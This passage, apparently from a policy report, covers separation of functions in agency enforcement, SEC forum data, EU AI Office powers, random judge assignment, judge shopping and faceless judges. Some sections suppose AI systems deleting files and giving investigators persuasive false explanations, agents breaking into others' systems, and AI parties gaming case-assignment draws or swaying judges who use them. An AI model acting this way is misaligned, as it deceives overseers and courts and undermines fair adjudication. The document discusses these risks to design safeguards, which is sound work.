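4. **No investigator as her boss.** She may not work under the supervision of anyone who investigates or prosecutes for the agency, even if that person has nothing to do with the case.
5. **No investigator as her adviser.** An employee who investigated or prosecuted the case may not help decide it, or a factually related one, at the first decision or on review within the agency. He may take part only as a witness or as counsel in public proceedings.

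The subsection does not apply to applications for initial licences, to disputes over the rates and practices of public utilities, or to "the agency or a member or members of the body comprising the agency". The last exemption matters most for enforcement. The SEC's commissioners vote on whether to bring a case, and if the defendant loses before an administrative law judge, they hear the first appeal. The enforcement staff may not advise them privately on that appeal, but the commissioners may judge charges they approved. The law firm Willkie lists this among the main criticisms of the system.

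The exemption exists because agency heads set policy partly by choosing which cases to bring and partly by deciding them, and a five-member commission cannot easily split itself in two. Congress could create a second body to hear the appeals, as it did for workplace safety, where one agency inspects employers and a separate commission hears their challenges. But the two bodies may then disagree about what the law requires.

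### *Withrow v. Larkin*

In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court considered whether the Constitution requires separation when no statute does. Wisconsin's medical examining board, made up of practising physicians, could suspend a doctor's licence. According to Quimbee's *Withrow v. Larkin*, the board investigated Dr Larkin and then told him it would hold a hearing on whether to suspend him. He persuaded a federal court to block the hearing because the same people would be investigating and judging him.

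The Supreme Court reversed that decision, holding that combining the two functions "does not, without more, constitute a due process violation", in the words of the official summary published by GovInfo. The Court presumed that the board's members were honest, so Larkin needed evidence of a particular risk of bias. It also noted that a judge may find enough evidence to justify an arrest and later preside at the trial.

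That comparison seems weak, because a judge who approves an arrest relies on evidence the police bring her, while the board collected its own. *Williams* also casts doubt on the ruling. The law review article *Accusers as Adjudicators in Agency Enforcement Proceedings* argues that the case raises a substantial question about agencies whose heads both accuse and adjudicate. A commissioner who votes to charge someone and later judges him does seem a lot like the prosecutor in *Williams*. But the Court did not discuss agencies in that case, and *Withrow* remains the general rule for them.

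### *SEC v. Jarkesy*

*Jarkesy* (2024) moved some SEC cases to juries on other grounds. Before 2010, the SEC could fine registered firms and individuals, such as brokers, in its own proceedings, but had to go to court to fine anyone else. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let the SEC use its own proceedings to seek fines from anyone. The SEC then brought an in-house fraud case against George Jarkesy, an investment adviser, and his firm.

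The Supreme Court held 6–3 that a defendant has a right to a jury when the SEC seeks civil penalties for securities fraud, according to SCOTUSblog's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy*. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the claim was modelled on ordinary fraud and that only courts of law traditionally imposed this kind of penalty. He also stressed the consequences of the SEC's choice of forum. Defendants get a jury in court but not in the SEC's in-house proceedings, and courts review in-house decisions deferentially, as Cooley PubCo (2024) explains.

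The ruling fully separates investigators from adjudicators in these cases, although the Court did not find that the SEC's judges were biased. The effect on other agencies is less clear. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court allowed in-house penalties for breaches of workplace safety rules. According to a post on the Notice & Comment blog, the majority in *Jarkesy* distinguished that case at length but also seemed to end its force as precedent.

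### Did the SEC win more often before its own judges?

In May 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the SEC had won against 90 percent of defendants in contested cases before its own judges since October 2010, compared with 69 percent in federal court. The SEC replied that the two forums heard different kinds of cases (JD Supra, *The SEC Justifies its Home Court Advantage*). An update through September 2015 put the figures at 86 and 70 percent, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

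*Are the SEC's Administrative Law Judges Biased?* (Velikonja 2017) tests the claim against enforcement actions the SEC filed in fiscal years 2007 to 2015. The results depend heavily on which cases are included.

| Cases counted | SEC wins in court | SEC wins in-house |
|---|---|---|
| Trials only | 105 of 127 (83%) | 139 of 156 (89%) |
| Trials, plus dismissals the SEC opposed | 105 of 156 (67%) | 139 of 156 (89%) |
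| All of these, plus cases decided without a trial | 449 of 513 (88%) | 146 of 163 (90%) |
| All of these, plus cases the SEC apparently dropped as unwinnable | 449 of 560 (80%) | 146 of 164 (89%) |

Only the second row comes close to the newspaper's figures. It leaves out summary judgments, in which a judge decides without a trial because the important facts are not in real dispute. The SEC won 344 of the 357 summary judgments in court, so omitting them makes its court record look much worse. In 80 of those 344 wins, the defendant had already pleaded guilty or lost a criminal case over the same conduct. Without those 80 cases, the SEC's success rate in court falls only to 85 percent.

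The mix of cases also mattered. The SEC lost more than 40 percent of contested insider trading cases and almost 30 percent of those about companies' accounts, but less than 10 percent of the rest. It filed most of the harder kinds in court. After adjusting for the type of case, the type of defendant and any related criminal case, Velikonja found no statistically significant difference between the forums in cases that judges decided.

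This does not rule out a home advantage. She estimated that the odds of an SEC win were 1.25 times as high in-house as in court, and her published figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.6 to 2.6. If the SEC wins 87.5 percent of cases in court, that range means it wins between about 80 and 95 percent of similar cases in-house. When she included the dropped cases, the odds were 2.2 times as high and the difference was statistically significant, but it was no longer significant when she excluded 20 cases with no recorded reason for dismissal.

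Velikonja's main warning is that the SEC chose the forum. Equal win rates would suggest that its in-house judges favoured it if it sent them its weaker cases, and the opposite if it sent them its stronger ones. She could not observe how strong the SEC thought each case was, and concluded that win rates are a poor measure of fairness. Justice Gorsuch nevertheless cited the 90 and 69 percent figures in *Jarkesy* seven years later.

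The choice between suing in court and bringing a case in-house can look arbitrary in individual cases. The SEC sued 27 defendants in court over insider trading connected with the hedge fund Galleon, but brought its case against a 28th, Rajat Gupta, in-house. Gupta objected to being treated differently, and the SEC moved his case to court, where he lost.

Politics may also affect the choice of venue. *A Tale of Two Enforcement Venues* (Xin Zheng, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) summarises a study of public companies and their managers that measured how often the SEC's chair met the members of Congress who represented each defendant. Each additional meeting was associated with a roughly 14 percent higher probability of an in-house case, and with penalties 8.6 percent lower for connected defendants in those cases. Zheng cautions that the link with penalties may not be causal, but it suggests that an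 agency can also use a forum it controls to treat a defendant leniently.

Most defendants settle before either kind of judge decides their case, as roughly three-quarters did in Velikonja's data, so a home advantage might mainly affect the terms they accept. In *Legal Outcomes and Home-Court Advantage*, Helland and Vojta (2023) compared cases that the Dodd-Frank Act was likely to move in-house with cases it was unlikely to move, before and after the change. They estimate that the Act made defendants 30 percentage points more likely to settle and 36 points more likely to receive a non-monetary penalty, but 24 points less likely to receive a monetary one. Defendants may have settled because they expected to lose in-house, or because the SEC offered them cheaper terms.

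Reviews of the judges themselves have been more favourable. Carton (2016) reports that the SEC's inspector general found no evidence of bias, though that office is part of the SEC. In *An Empirical Study of the Record of the SEC's ALJs*, the law professor David Zaring read five years of the judges' opinions and called them unbiased. On this evidence, the agency's power to choose the forum looks like a bigger problem than the judges it employs.

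### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union lets one institution both investigate and adjudicate cases about general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to request technical documents, test models, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

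The main safeguard is review by a court. Under the AI Act, the Court of Justice of the European Union has unlimited jurisdiction over these fines, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them. In *Menarini v Italy* (2011), a competition authority had both investigated and fined a company. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this similar arrangement because the Italian courts could fully review the decision. Such review goes further than the deferential review Roberts described. But it happens only after the Commission has decided, and only if the company is willing to sue its regulator.

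A panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford University also support the AI Office (Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*). They can challenge a weak technical argument but do not decide the case.

The only reported uses of these powers so far are requests for information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, dates the first ones to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One set covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can test a model itself.

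The EU AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents in which their agents broke into other organisations' systems. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to a Euronews story relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Investigators have to make such judgments, but if the same officials later recommend a fine, they will be assessing companies they already thought had told them too little.

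### When the party is an AI system

Investigating an AI system usually means using it. An official who questions a model every day for three months may absorb its way of describing its own behaviour. Separating the roles spares the adjudicator that exposure, since she can read the test results and hear both sides without speaking to the model.

This protection weakens if the adjudicator learns the facts only through the investigator. Suppose the model deleted a company's files and told the investigator that it had misread an instruction. If the investigator believes this and writes "the model misread an instruction" in her report, the adjudicator receives the model's explanation as a human official's finding. Section 554(d) would not prevent this, because it lets investigators testify in public proceedings. An agency could require reports to identify every claim that rests only on the model's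 own account, and to attach the computer logs.

Separation also cannot help with a case that never reaches the adjudicator. If 100 systems break a rule and persuasive explanations lead investigators to drop 30 cases, even a perfect adjudicator sees only 70. Separation protects a party from an overzealous investigator better than it protects the public from an investigator the party has won over. A second team, ideally one that has not used the systems involved, could re-examine a sample of the dropped cases.

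A bigger problem arises if both staffs use the same AI system for their own work. Suppose an investigator and an adjudicator each have a 20 percent chance of accepting a false explanation. If their mistakes are independent, both accept it 4 percent of the time. If both rely on the same AI summary and their mistakes come from it, the figure could be close to 20 percent.

Existing rules cover part of this problem. A US Department of Transportation rule, in eCFR's *Separation of functions*, bars enforcement staff from giving decision-makers private advice or "factual materials". An AI assistant that had stored the investigators' files and then answered the adjudicator's questions could pass on both the advice and the materials without anyone intending it. Separate accounts with no shared memory would keep the files from reaching the adjudicator, but they would not remove a bias in the model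 itself, which matters most when the model's developer is the party.

American law may not require separation for the decisions that AI regulators are most likely to make. Section 554 excludes decisions that rest solely on inspections or tests, and the rules in 554(d) do not apply to initial licences. If Congress required AI developers to get a licence for each new model, the official who had spent months testing the model could also decide whether to approve it, unless the statute prohibited this.

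## Random case assignment and selection by lot

The SEC could decide whether to bring a case before a court or before its own judges, and private litigants also try to choose who will judge them. Courts usually assign judges at random so that a party cannot pick one who favours it. The party also cannot tell which judge to bribe, threaten or befriend until it learns the result of the draw.

When a case arrives, a computer typically draws a judge from the standing bench, a small group of professionals whom any regular litigant can identify years ahead. Jurors come from the general population, so a party usually doesn't know who they will be until the court summons them, and they go home after the verdict. Some societies have also filled public offices by lot, a practice called sortition. This keeps factions from controlling appointments, but an official who serves for a year is an easy target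 once her term begins.

### Athenian juries

According to Marcondes, Peixoto and Stern's *Assessing randomness in case assignment* (2019), ancient Athens filled most public offices by lot between 507 and 322 BCE, but elected its military chiefs and treasurers. Short terms and frequent rotation left less time to corrupt an official. Athens drew juries of 501 citizens from a pool of 6,000, and used up to 2,501 in especially important cases. Jurors swore not to discuss the case with one another and voted by secret ballot, so a briber could not check how a juror had voted.

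By the later fourth century BCE, Athens chose its juries by lot on the morning of the trial. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, traditionally attributed to Aristotle, describes the procedure, and archaeologists have found pieces of the allotment machine, the *kleroterion*.

1. Each potential juror handed in a ticket with his name on it.
2. An attendant placed the tickets in slots on a slab, which had several columns and many rows.
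3. An official released black and white cubes from a tube on the side of the slab, one for each row.
4. If the cube was white, everyone in that row served that day. If it was black, they all went home.
5. Each selected juror then drew a token marked with the letter of a courtroom, and officials drew lots again to match magistrates to courtrooms.

The same text names a general, Anytus, as the first Athenian to bribe a jury, late in the fifth century. Jurors at that time seem to have sat in the same court all year, so a litigant could find out who would judge him. The daily draw was probably a response to this kind of corruption.

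### What a draw does to the price of a bribe

Suppose a party has a 50 percent chance of winning a case worth $1 million to it, and a $100,000 bribe would make a judge certain to rule in its favor. If the party knows which judge will hear the case, the bribe adds $500,000 to the case's expected value. If the court instead picks one of ten judges at random after the bribe, the party has only a 10 percent chance of getting the judge it paid. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 percent, which is worth $50,000, half the price of the bribe. Bribing all ten judges would cost $1 million to gain $500,000. At these prices, bribery loses money once the bench has more than five judges.

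The party could instead promise to pay only the judge who gets the case. It would then spend $100,000 at most, but it would still have to approach all ten judges, and any of them might report it. A party with many cases can also keep one judge on retainer, as Montesinos did in Peru. With ten cases a year before a bench of ten, it has about a 65 percent chance of drawing that judge at least once in the year.

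Random selection doesn't prevent bribery if a party can wait for the draw and then bribe whoever is chosen. Athens prevented this by holding the trial on the day of the draw. Modern courts usually name the judge when the case begins, months before she decides anything important, so random assignment does more to stop parties from choosing their judge than from bribing her.

With a jury, the cost of bribery depends on the size of the pool. A briber who knows the 501 jurors in advance needs to bribe 251 of them. If he has to act before they are drawn, he must bribe about half the pool for an even chance of a majority, assuming the honest jurors all vote against him. The last column of the table assumes each person he approaches has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting him.

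| Pool | Bribes needed | Chance that nobody reports him |
|---|---|---|
| 501 (jury known in advance) | 251 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 61% |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 6,000 | 3,000 | 5% |

A defendant who needs only one juror to block a unanimous verdict has an easier task. He must still bribe about 5.6 percent of the pool, or about 5,600 people in a county with 100,000 potential jurors, to have an even chance of reaching at least one of the 12 jurors.

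### Why a draw does nothing against pool-wide influence

Suppose again that each of ten judges has a 50 percent chance of ruling for the party. Bribing the judge who is known to be hearing the case raises the party's chance by 50 percentage points, but bribing one judge before a random draw raises it by only 5. If a newspaper or an AI system instead makes every judge 5 points more likely to rule for the party, the party gains 5 points whether or not the judge is drawn at random. Under a random draw, a slight influence on all ten judges therefore helps the party as much as bribing one of them.

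A large jury can even magnify this kind of influence. If each of 501 jurors independently has a 48 percent chance of voting for a party, that party wins a majority about 19 percent of the time. If something raises every juror's chance to 52 percent, the party wins about 81 percent of the time. Athenian juries were very expensive to bribe because they were so large, but their size would not have protected them against a rumour the whole city had heard.

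### Arguments for and against the lot

Marcondes and colleagues compare case assignment to a clinical trial. If patients could choose their treatment, richer and better-informed patients would get the one they preferred, and they might have recovered without it. Random assignment makes the treatment independent of patients' preferences. Courts have the same reason to prevent litigants' preferences from affecting which judge they get.

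The political theorist Peter Stone argues in *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) that a lottery keeps reasons out of a decision, including good ones, so it makes sense where bad reasons are the greater danger. Oliver Dowlen calls this exclusion of reasons the "blind break" in *The Political Potential of Sortition* (2008) and sees it as the lot's main value in protecting against factions. Neil Duxbury, in *Random Justice* (1999), thinks lawyers have underrated lotteries in general and attributes their resistance to a belief that the legal process matters more than its outcomes.

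Samaha's *Randomization in adjudication* points out an apparent inconsistency. A judge who decides a case by flipping a coin commits serious misconduct, yet courts assign cases by lottery to judges who may decide them differently. If six of ten judges would dismiss a claim and four would let it proceed, the plaintiff has a 40 percent chance of proceeding, as with a weighted coin. Samaha still defends random assignment because it distributes the best judges fairly, roughly preserves the mix of judges that the appointments process produced, and lets researchers study how judges differ. Random assignment also protects against influence by the parties, which is probably a stronger reason for using it. Deciding the case by coin flip would provide that protection too, but would ignore the evidence.

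Expertise is the main good reason to choose a particular judge for a case, and a lottery excludes it. China offers some evidence on what courts lose as a result. In many Chinese courts, senior judges or staff used to assign cases by hand, which let them match hard cases to experienced judges but also let personal connections influence the choice. From 2014 the Supreme People's Court pushed courts to automate assignment. In *Algorithm as Manager*, a draft marked preliminary and incomplete, Zuo (2025) identifies eight provinces that adopted random assignment and 18 that adopted machine-learning systems trained on past cases.

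Under random assignment, experienced judges no longer got the more complex cases. An index of court performance fell by 0.05 standard deviations, mostly because appeals increased, and an index of judges' effort fell by 0.11, with shorter verdicts that cited fewer laws. Courts that used machine learning in assigning cases showed no significant change. The losses are small, and the indices do not measure how often a party got the judge it wanted, which the reform was meant to prevent. The machine-learning systems may also have learned the old favouritism along with the practice of giving complex cases to experienced judges.

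Lindley, a statistician quoted by Marcondes and colleagues, argued that an experiment needs an allocation that nothing relevant influences, and that randomness is only a convenient way to achieve this. The same is true of assigning cases to judges. A fixed rota gives every judge exactly the same share of cases, but lawyers can work out whose turn is next. A draw can still protect a judge if it sends her twice as many cases as another, provided that nobody outside the court can steer or predict it.

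### The patent court in Waco

In 2018 Alan Albright, a former patent litigator, became a federal judge in the Western District of Texas. He set up his chambers in Waco, where he was the only district judge, so every civil case filed there went to him. He also made it known that he wanted patent cases. Ganglmair, Helmers and Love (2024) report in *Do Judicial Assignments Matter?* that the district received 17 patent cases a quarter in the year before he arrived and about 140 a quarter over the next three years. By 2021 one in four US patent suits was in Waco.

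Plaintiffs liked his schedule. It brought cases to trial within about 18 months, roughly as long as the Patent Office takes to reconsider a patent's validity at a defendant's request. The Office often refused such requests if the trial would come first, so a fast trial could keep the Office from reconsidering a weak patent.

In July 2022 the district began to spread new Waco patent cases across its twelve judges. Albright's share fell from 100 percent to an average of 11 percent, and new filings fell from 76 a month to 22. That works out to between two and three new cases a month for him, down from 76. Most plaintiffs who had been filing patent cases in the district stopped. Companies that specialise in enforcing patents were especially likely to leave, as were owners of relatively valuable but low-quality patents.

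Random assignment also let Ganglmair and colleagues compare similar cases before different judges. Albright's cases got earlier trial dates, and defendants in them were less likely to ask for a pause during a Patent Office review or to argue that the invention was ineligible for a patent. Helmers and Love received funding from a trade association for technology companies, which are often sued over patents, but the fall in filings is so large that it is hard to attribute to bias. The study excludes new cases that shared a patent with a pending one, because these were not randomly assigned. Plaintiffs who already had a case before Albright could use that exception to keep him.

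A 2024 opinion piece in Talking Points Memo reported early signs that some plaintiffs were moving to Marshall and Midland, two other Texas towns where they could still pick their judge. The piece also argued that judges gain from attracting patent cases, partly because a reputation as an expert can lead to a lucrative job later. *Will WDTX Remain A Patent Fixture Without Albright?* (Kass, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Albright was no longer the top patent judge even in his own district. He has since become a partner in a law firm's intellectual property litigation team (Law360's *Judge Albright Joins A&O Shearman In Austin*). Many former judges return to the work they did before, so this is no evidence that he courted cases to get such a job. But it does show why a court might not want to leave case assignment to judges who benefit from it.

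### Single-judge divisions and the 2024 policy

Almost all of the 94 federal district courts assign cases by some kind of random draw, but many draw only from the judges in the division where the plaintiff files. A plaintiff who files in a division with one judge will always be assigned that judge.

Courthouse News reports that the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, which challenged the approval of the abortion pill mifepristone, incorporated in Amarillo, Texas, a few months after the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Amarillo's only judge, Matthew Kacsmaryk, later suspended the approval. The New Republic's *Republicans Keep Turning to the Same Texas Judges to Block Biden’s Policies* counted 20 lawsuits by the Texas attorney general against the Biden administration, 13 of them filed in single-judge divisions.

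In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted a policy against judge shopping. Courts would randomly assign judges from the whole district in civil cases that seek to block or compel state or federal government action. The Conference's committee reasoned that the convenience of a nearby courthouse matters less when a ruling may affect a whole state or the country (U.S. Courts, *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment*, 2024). Critics objected that the policy seemed to leave out patent and bankruptcy cases (Bloomberg Law, *Judiciary Issues Guidance to Courts on New Judge Shopping Policy*, 2024).

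The Judicial Conference's policy limiting judge shopping was optional. Blackman (2024) noted in *The Text Of The Policy Approved By The Judicial Conference* that it was "prefaced by 'should'", and the chief judge of the Southern District of Texas welcomed guidance making clear that it was "not a mandate" (ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*). The Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, declined to change anything, and its chief judge cited a consensus among its judges. Polish law, by contrast, requires courts to assign most cases by lot, although Rzeczpospolita's *Losowy przydział spraw gwarancją sprawiedliwości* warns of attempts to change this.

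The Northern District of Texas still assigns cases by division, and the federal government now uses this system too. In KERA News' interview *Fort Worth-based Chief Judge Reed O’Connor can heavily influence some federal policy* (2026), the reporter Mattathias Schwartz noted that the Trump administration complains about individual judges who block its policies but seeks equally broad rulings from individual judges in North Texas.

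Talking Points Memo's *Paxton, the DOJ, and a Friendly Judge Took Five Hours* describes an extreme case. Texas sued the Justice Department in Wichita Falls, a single-judge division, over a Biden-era rule that let immigration judges shelve deportation cases. About an hour later, both sides jointly asked Judge O'Connor to strike the rule down. He gave them much of what they wanted 278 minutes after the suit began. Because the two sides agreed, there was no opponent to expose a weak argument or appeal a bad ruling. A random draw would at least have prevented them from choosing the judge.

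Congress could require random assignment. A 2023 bill would have capped any judge's chance of getting a particular case at 25 percent. A Republican senator introduced another bill in July 2026, but *GOP Bill To Curb Judge Shopping May Have Limited Effect* (Bublé, 2026) reports that court observers doubt it would make much difference.

### Drawing again and predicting the draw

Even a random draw among many judges fails if a party can repeat it. In Chicago's federal court, brand owners often sue dozens or hundreds of online sellers at once, listing them in an attachment known as Schedule A. Only some judges allow this. Fackrell (2026), in *Judge Shopping & Schedule A (Guest Blog Post)*, describes plaintiffs who draw an unsympathetic judge, drop all but one defendant, and sue the rest in a new case that goes to a new judge. She compares them to a roulette player who reduces his bet after seeing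 where the ball will land.

A plaintiff who would be happy with any of three judges out of ten has a 30 percent chance of getting one of them on the first draw and a 76 percent chance of getting at least one within four draws.

Some plaintiffs say they drop defendants only to comply with each judge's view of how many sellers one suit may cover, but that doesn't explain why they then sue the same group together again. In January 2026 Judge Blakey called such refiling "a willful abuse of the judicial process" and dismissed a case permanently. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Greer Burns Law Firm Sanctioned for “Willfully Abusive” and “Egregious” SAD Scheme* (2026) argues that the dismissal is unlikely to deter anyone, since the law firm suffered no other penalty.

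Other lawyers seem to predict the draw. When an individual goes bankrupt under Chapter 7 of the US bankruptcy code, the court assigns a trustee to audit her finances and sell what she owns. *Manipulating Random Assignment* examined these assignments in Chicago, Los Angeles and parts of New York. In Chicago and New York, trustees in the same court had substantially different kinds of cases, which a fair draw should not produce. The study attributes this to lawyers who time their filings to get or avoid particular trustees. Debtors without lawyers were spread evenly among trustees, which supports that explanation. They were also among the poorest debtors, and the study concludes that trustee-shopping by lawyers burdens them most. Los Angeles had less of the problem because it ran its draw differently, which suggests that a better procedure can help.

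The evidence on company bankruptcies is less direct. Hüther and Kleiner studied US filings from 2010 to 2020 in *Are Judges Randomly Assigned to Chapter 11 Bankruptcies?* Under Chapter 11 a company tries to reorganise, but the judge can convert the case into a liquidation, which tends to hurt unsecured creditors (lenders with no claim on particular assets). Companies that had unsecured loans from hedge funds before filing were less likely to get a judge with a record of converting cases. The pattern was strongest when a fund had a seat on the company's board.

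Earlier researchers had found that the characteristics of the bankrupt companies did not predict which judge was assigned, and nearly all the bankruptcy courts they contacted described their assignments as random. Hüther and Kleiner do not show how anyone influenced or foresaw the assignments. But their result held when they compared filings in the same office and year, so a fund's choice of a friendlier city cannot easily explain the result. They recommend a properly random process or more judges, since assignments are harder to predict with more judges, even if the draw is imperfect.

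### Why audits cannot clear a secret draw

Brazil's Supreme Court assigns each case to one justice, who can sometimes decide it alone and otherwise reports on it to the others. The court says its software assigns cases at random, taking account of related cases and workloads, but it keeps the program secret. Marcondes and colleagues tested the assignments using 628,819 cases from 2008 to 2017.

The researchers estimated each seat's probability of receiving a new case of a given type. With eleven seats, equal treatment would give each about 9 percent over the long run. For nearly every type of case, the differences between seats were too large to be chance, but most were small, and few of the probabilities exceeded 15 percent. The researchers could not tell whether these differences came from a flaw or from legitimate rules, because the court did not release the workloads or identify which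 cases had skipped the draw.

Even with better data, no statistical test of the totals would detect a clerk who fixed one assignment among 10,000, and that might be the one case a powerful defendant cared about. Marcondes and colleagues therefore recommend open software and records that let the parties check each draw. They reject the idea that secrecy makes a draw safer, citing the nineteenth-century cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued that a good system should remain secure even if an enemy obtains its design. Secrecy also gives the insiders who run the system a chance to abuse it.

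### When the party is an AI system

An AI party could exploit all of these weaknesses faster than a law firm. If bankruptcy lawyers can learn when to file, a system that reads every assignment on a court's public docket could probably find subtler patterns. Some common random-number generators are predictable to anyone who has seen enough of their output. An assignment system based on machine learning may be even easier to exploit, because a party with similar data could train a model to imitate it, then reword its complaint until the model picked the judge the party wanted.

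AI also makes it cheaper to prepare for a judge before the court names her. Suppose a law firm charges $20,000 to study one judge's past rulings and work out which arguments persuade her. Studying all twelve judges on a bench would cost $240,000, most of it wasted, so a sensible party waits for the draw. If an AI system can do the same work for $100 a judge, the party can study the whole bench for $1,200. The draw still stops the party from choosing the most sympathetic judge, but the party no longer has to wait for the result before preparing.

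Juries are harder to study in advance, but American lawyers can remove some jurors after the draw. In a federal civil trial, each side can usually strike three without giving a reason. Suppose a court needs 12 jurors and calls 18, of whom nine lean each way. If both sides strike blindly, the jury will average six of each. If one side has an AI system that identifies every hostile juror and the other strikes blindly, the jury will average about seven to five in the first side's favour. Real predictions would be less accurate, so the advantage would be smaller. England abolished strikes of this kind in 1988, which leaves more of the selection to chance.

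Random assignment gives less protection against an AI system's influence on judges as more of them use it. Suppose judges who use the system are more sympathetic to it when it is a party. If 30 percent of the bench uses it and the system can choose its judge, it will always get a user, whereas a random draw gives it one only 30 percent of the time. If 80 percent use it, that chance rises to 80 percent, and if every judge uses it, the draw offers no protection from that influence.

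A draw could be more useful for choosing the people who evaluate AI systems. A draw from California's registry of auditors, for example, would stop a developer from picking the most lenient firm. But few organisations can test the most advanced models. If only four were on the list, a developer could build close ties with all of them, particularly if it could offer each one future work.

### Making the draw verifiable and late

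A court can run a draw that outsiders can check and that no one can predict when they file.

1. The court publishes a numbered list of available judges and the exact rule for the draw.
2. It closes filing for the day and gives each new case a number.
3. It waits for a public random value that did not exist when filing closed. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, runs a service designed to publish one every minute.
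4. A hash function, a standard formula that scrambles its input into a large number, combines the random value with the case number.
5. The court divides the result by the number of judges, and the remainder picks the judge. If the result were 7,834,211 and there were twelve judges numbered 0 to 11, the remainder would be 11, and judge 11 would get the case.

Anyone can repeat the calculation, so a clerk cannot quietly change the outcome. But if the formula used the text of the complaint, and a party knew the random value before it filed, an AI system could change a comma and recalculate until it got the judge it wanted. With twelve judges, this would take about twelve attempts on average. The court also has to trust whoever publishes the random value, though it can rely less on any one publisher by combining values from several independent sources that commit to them in advance.

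Even when assignment is verifiably random, a plaintiff can drop a case and refile it to try for a different judge, so the court also needs a rule that sends refiled cases back to the first judge. Randomness does not help if the list has only one judge.

Disclosing the judge's name late gives a party less time to try to influence her. One judge could manage the case until it is ready, and the court could then draw another to hear and decide it a day or two later. Hiding the second judge's name even after the draw would extend the protection but have its own drawbacks. A late draw would also require her to learn the case quickly, which might make her more dependent on the parties' summaries, and an AI party would be very good at writing those.

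The parties would also have little time to find out whether the judge owned shares in one of them. The court could solve this by asking every judge on the list to check for conflicts before the draw. But on a small bench, several withdrawals could leave only two or three possible judges, and the party would have as long as it liked to prepare for each of them.

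## Anonymous judges and juries

Drawing the judge late leaves a party only a day or two to reach her. A court can extend that protection to the whole case by never telling the party who the judge is. Zamir and Engel, in *Sunlight Is the Best Disinfectant-Or Is It?*, argue for wider use of anonymous decision-makers because nobody can harm or reward a person they cannot identify.

An anonymous judge can undo the protection by revealing her identity in the hope of a reward. Zamir and Engel think this is less likely when the losers could punish her as easily as the winners could reward her. A member of a research-funding committee who tells a successful applicant how she voted risks the unsuccessful ones finding out. A regulator who quietly tells a company that she helped it has less to fear, because the public is too scattered to retaliate.

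### What a court can hide, and from whom

Withholding a judge's name from the parties makes it harder for a defendant to bribe or threaten her. If her name is withheld only from the public, the parties still know it, but she is protected from strangers such as reporters or the defendant's supporters.

A court can also name its judges but hide who wrote an opinion and how each judge voted. The Court of Justice of the European Union lists the judges who decided a case and publishes a single judgment with no dissents. As with the secret ballot in Athens, a briber cannot check how a judge voted, and a government deciding whether to reappoint her cannot tell whether she ruled against it.

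Anonymity can also be temporary. According to Zamir and Engel, the World Health Organization hid the names of the committee that advised it on the 2009 influenza pandemic until the committee had finished its work. The committee that chooses the companies in the S&P 500 share index, by contrast, keeps its members' names secret indefinitely. Either kind of committee can still publish its reasons.

### Faceless judges in Colombia and Peru

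Colombia introduced anonymous judges in the early 1990s for drug and terrorism cases, after traffickers had murdered many judges. Peru followed in 1992, during its war with the Shining Path. In both countries, the judges typically sat behind one-way glass and spoke through devices that distorted their voices.

The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the conviction rate under Colombia's new system was up to 70 percent, compared with less than 10 percent in ordinary courts. Judges who no longer feared for their lives may have become willing to convict guilty people. But the special courts may also have had stronger cases, or given defendants less chance to answer them, and a conviction rate does not show how many of those convicted were guilty. Most of the early defendants were middlemen and contract killers, so the courts had not yet tried the people best able to track down a judge. Colombia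 abandoned the system in 1999.

More is known about Peru's mistakes. In *Case of Castillo-Petruzzi et al. v. Peru* (1999), four Chileans complained that a faceless military court had sentenced them to life imprisonment for treason. A defence lawyer, Gloria Cano, told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that her client wore a hood and restraints at the preliminary hearing, and that nobody told her the charges. She said she saw the case file, of about 1,000 pages, only on the day before the first ruling. She had about an hour with it and had to share it with the other defendants' lawyers. She could not cross-examine witnesses.

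The Court held unanimously that Peru had violated Article 8(1) of the American Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a competent, independent and impartial tribunal. The armed forces were fighting the insurgents while also judging them. The defendants did not know who their judges were, so they could not assess the judges' competence, and Peruvian law did not allow these judges to recuse themselves. Because so much else was wrong with the trial, the judgment does not settle whether an otherwise fair civilian court would have violated the Convention by hiding its judges' names.

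The same difficulty affects the evidence on wrongful convictions. Between 1996 and 1999 a special commission reviewed terrorism cases, and President Fujimori pardoned about 500 people on its advice. Peru had also rewarded suspects for informing on others, which probably accounts for many of the errors. Some defendants were rightly convicted but still had to be tried again. A faceless military court sentenced the Shining Path's leader, Abimael Guzmán, in 1992, and a civilian court convicted him again in 2006.

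### Mexico's faceless judges

The constitutional amendment that made Mexico's judges stand for election also allows some of them to be anonymous. Under the new text of Article 20, courts may take "necessary measures" in organised-crime cases, including hiding a judge's identity (El Orbe, 2024). Officials argue that this will protect judges from *plata o plomo*, "silver or lead", meaning a bribe or a bullet. The think tank México Evalúa (2025) objects that anonymity violates human rights, and Reverón Boulton (2025), in *Jueces sin rostro*, calls it a serious setback for those rights.

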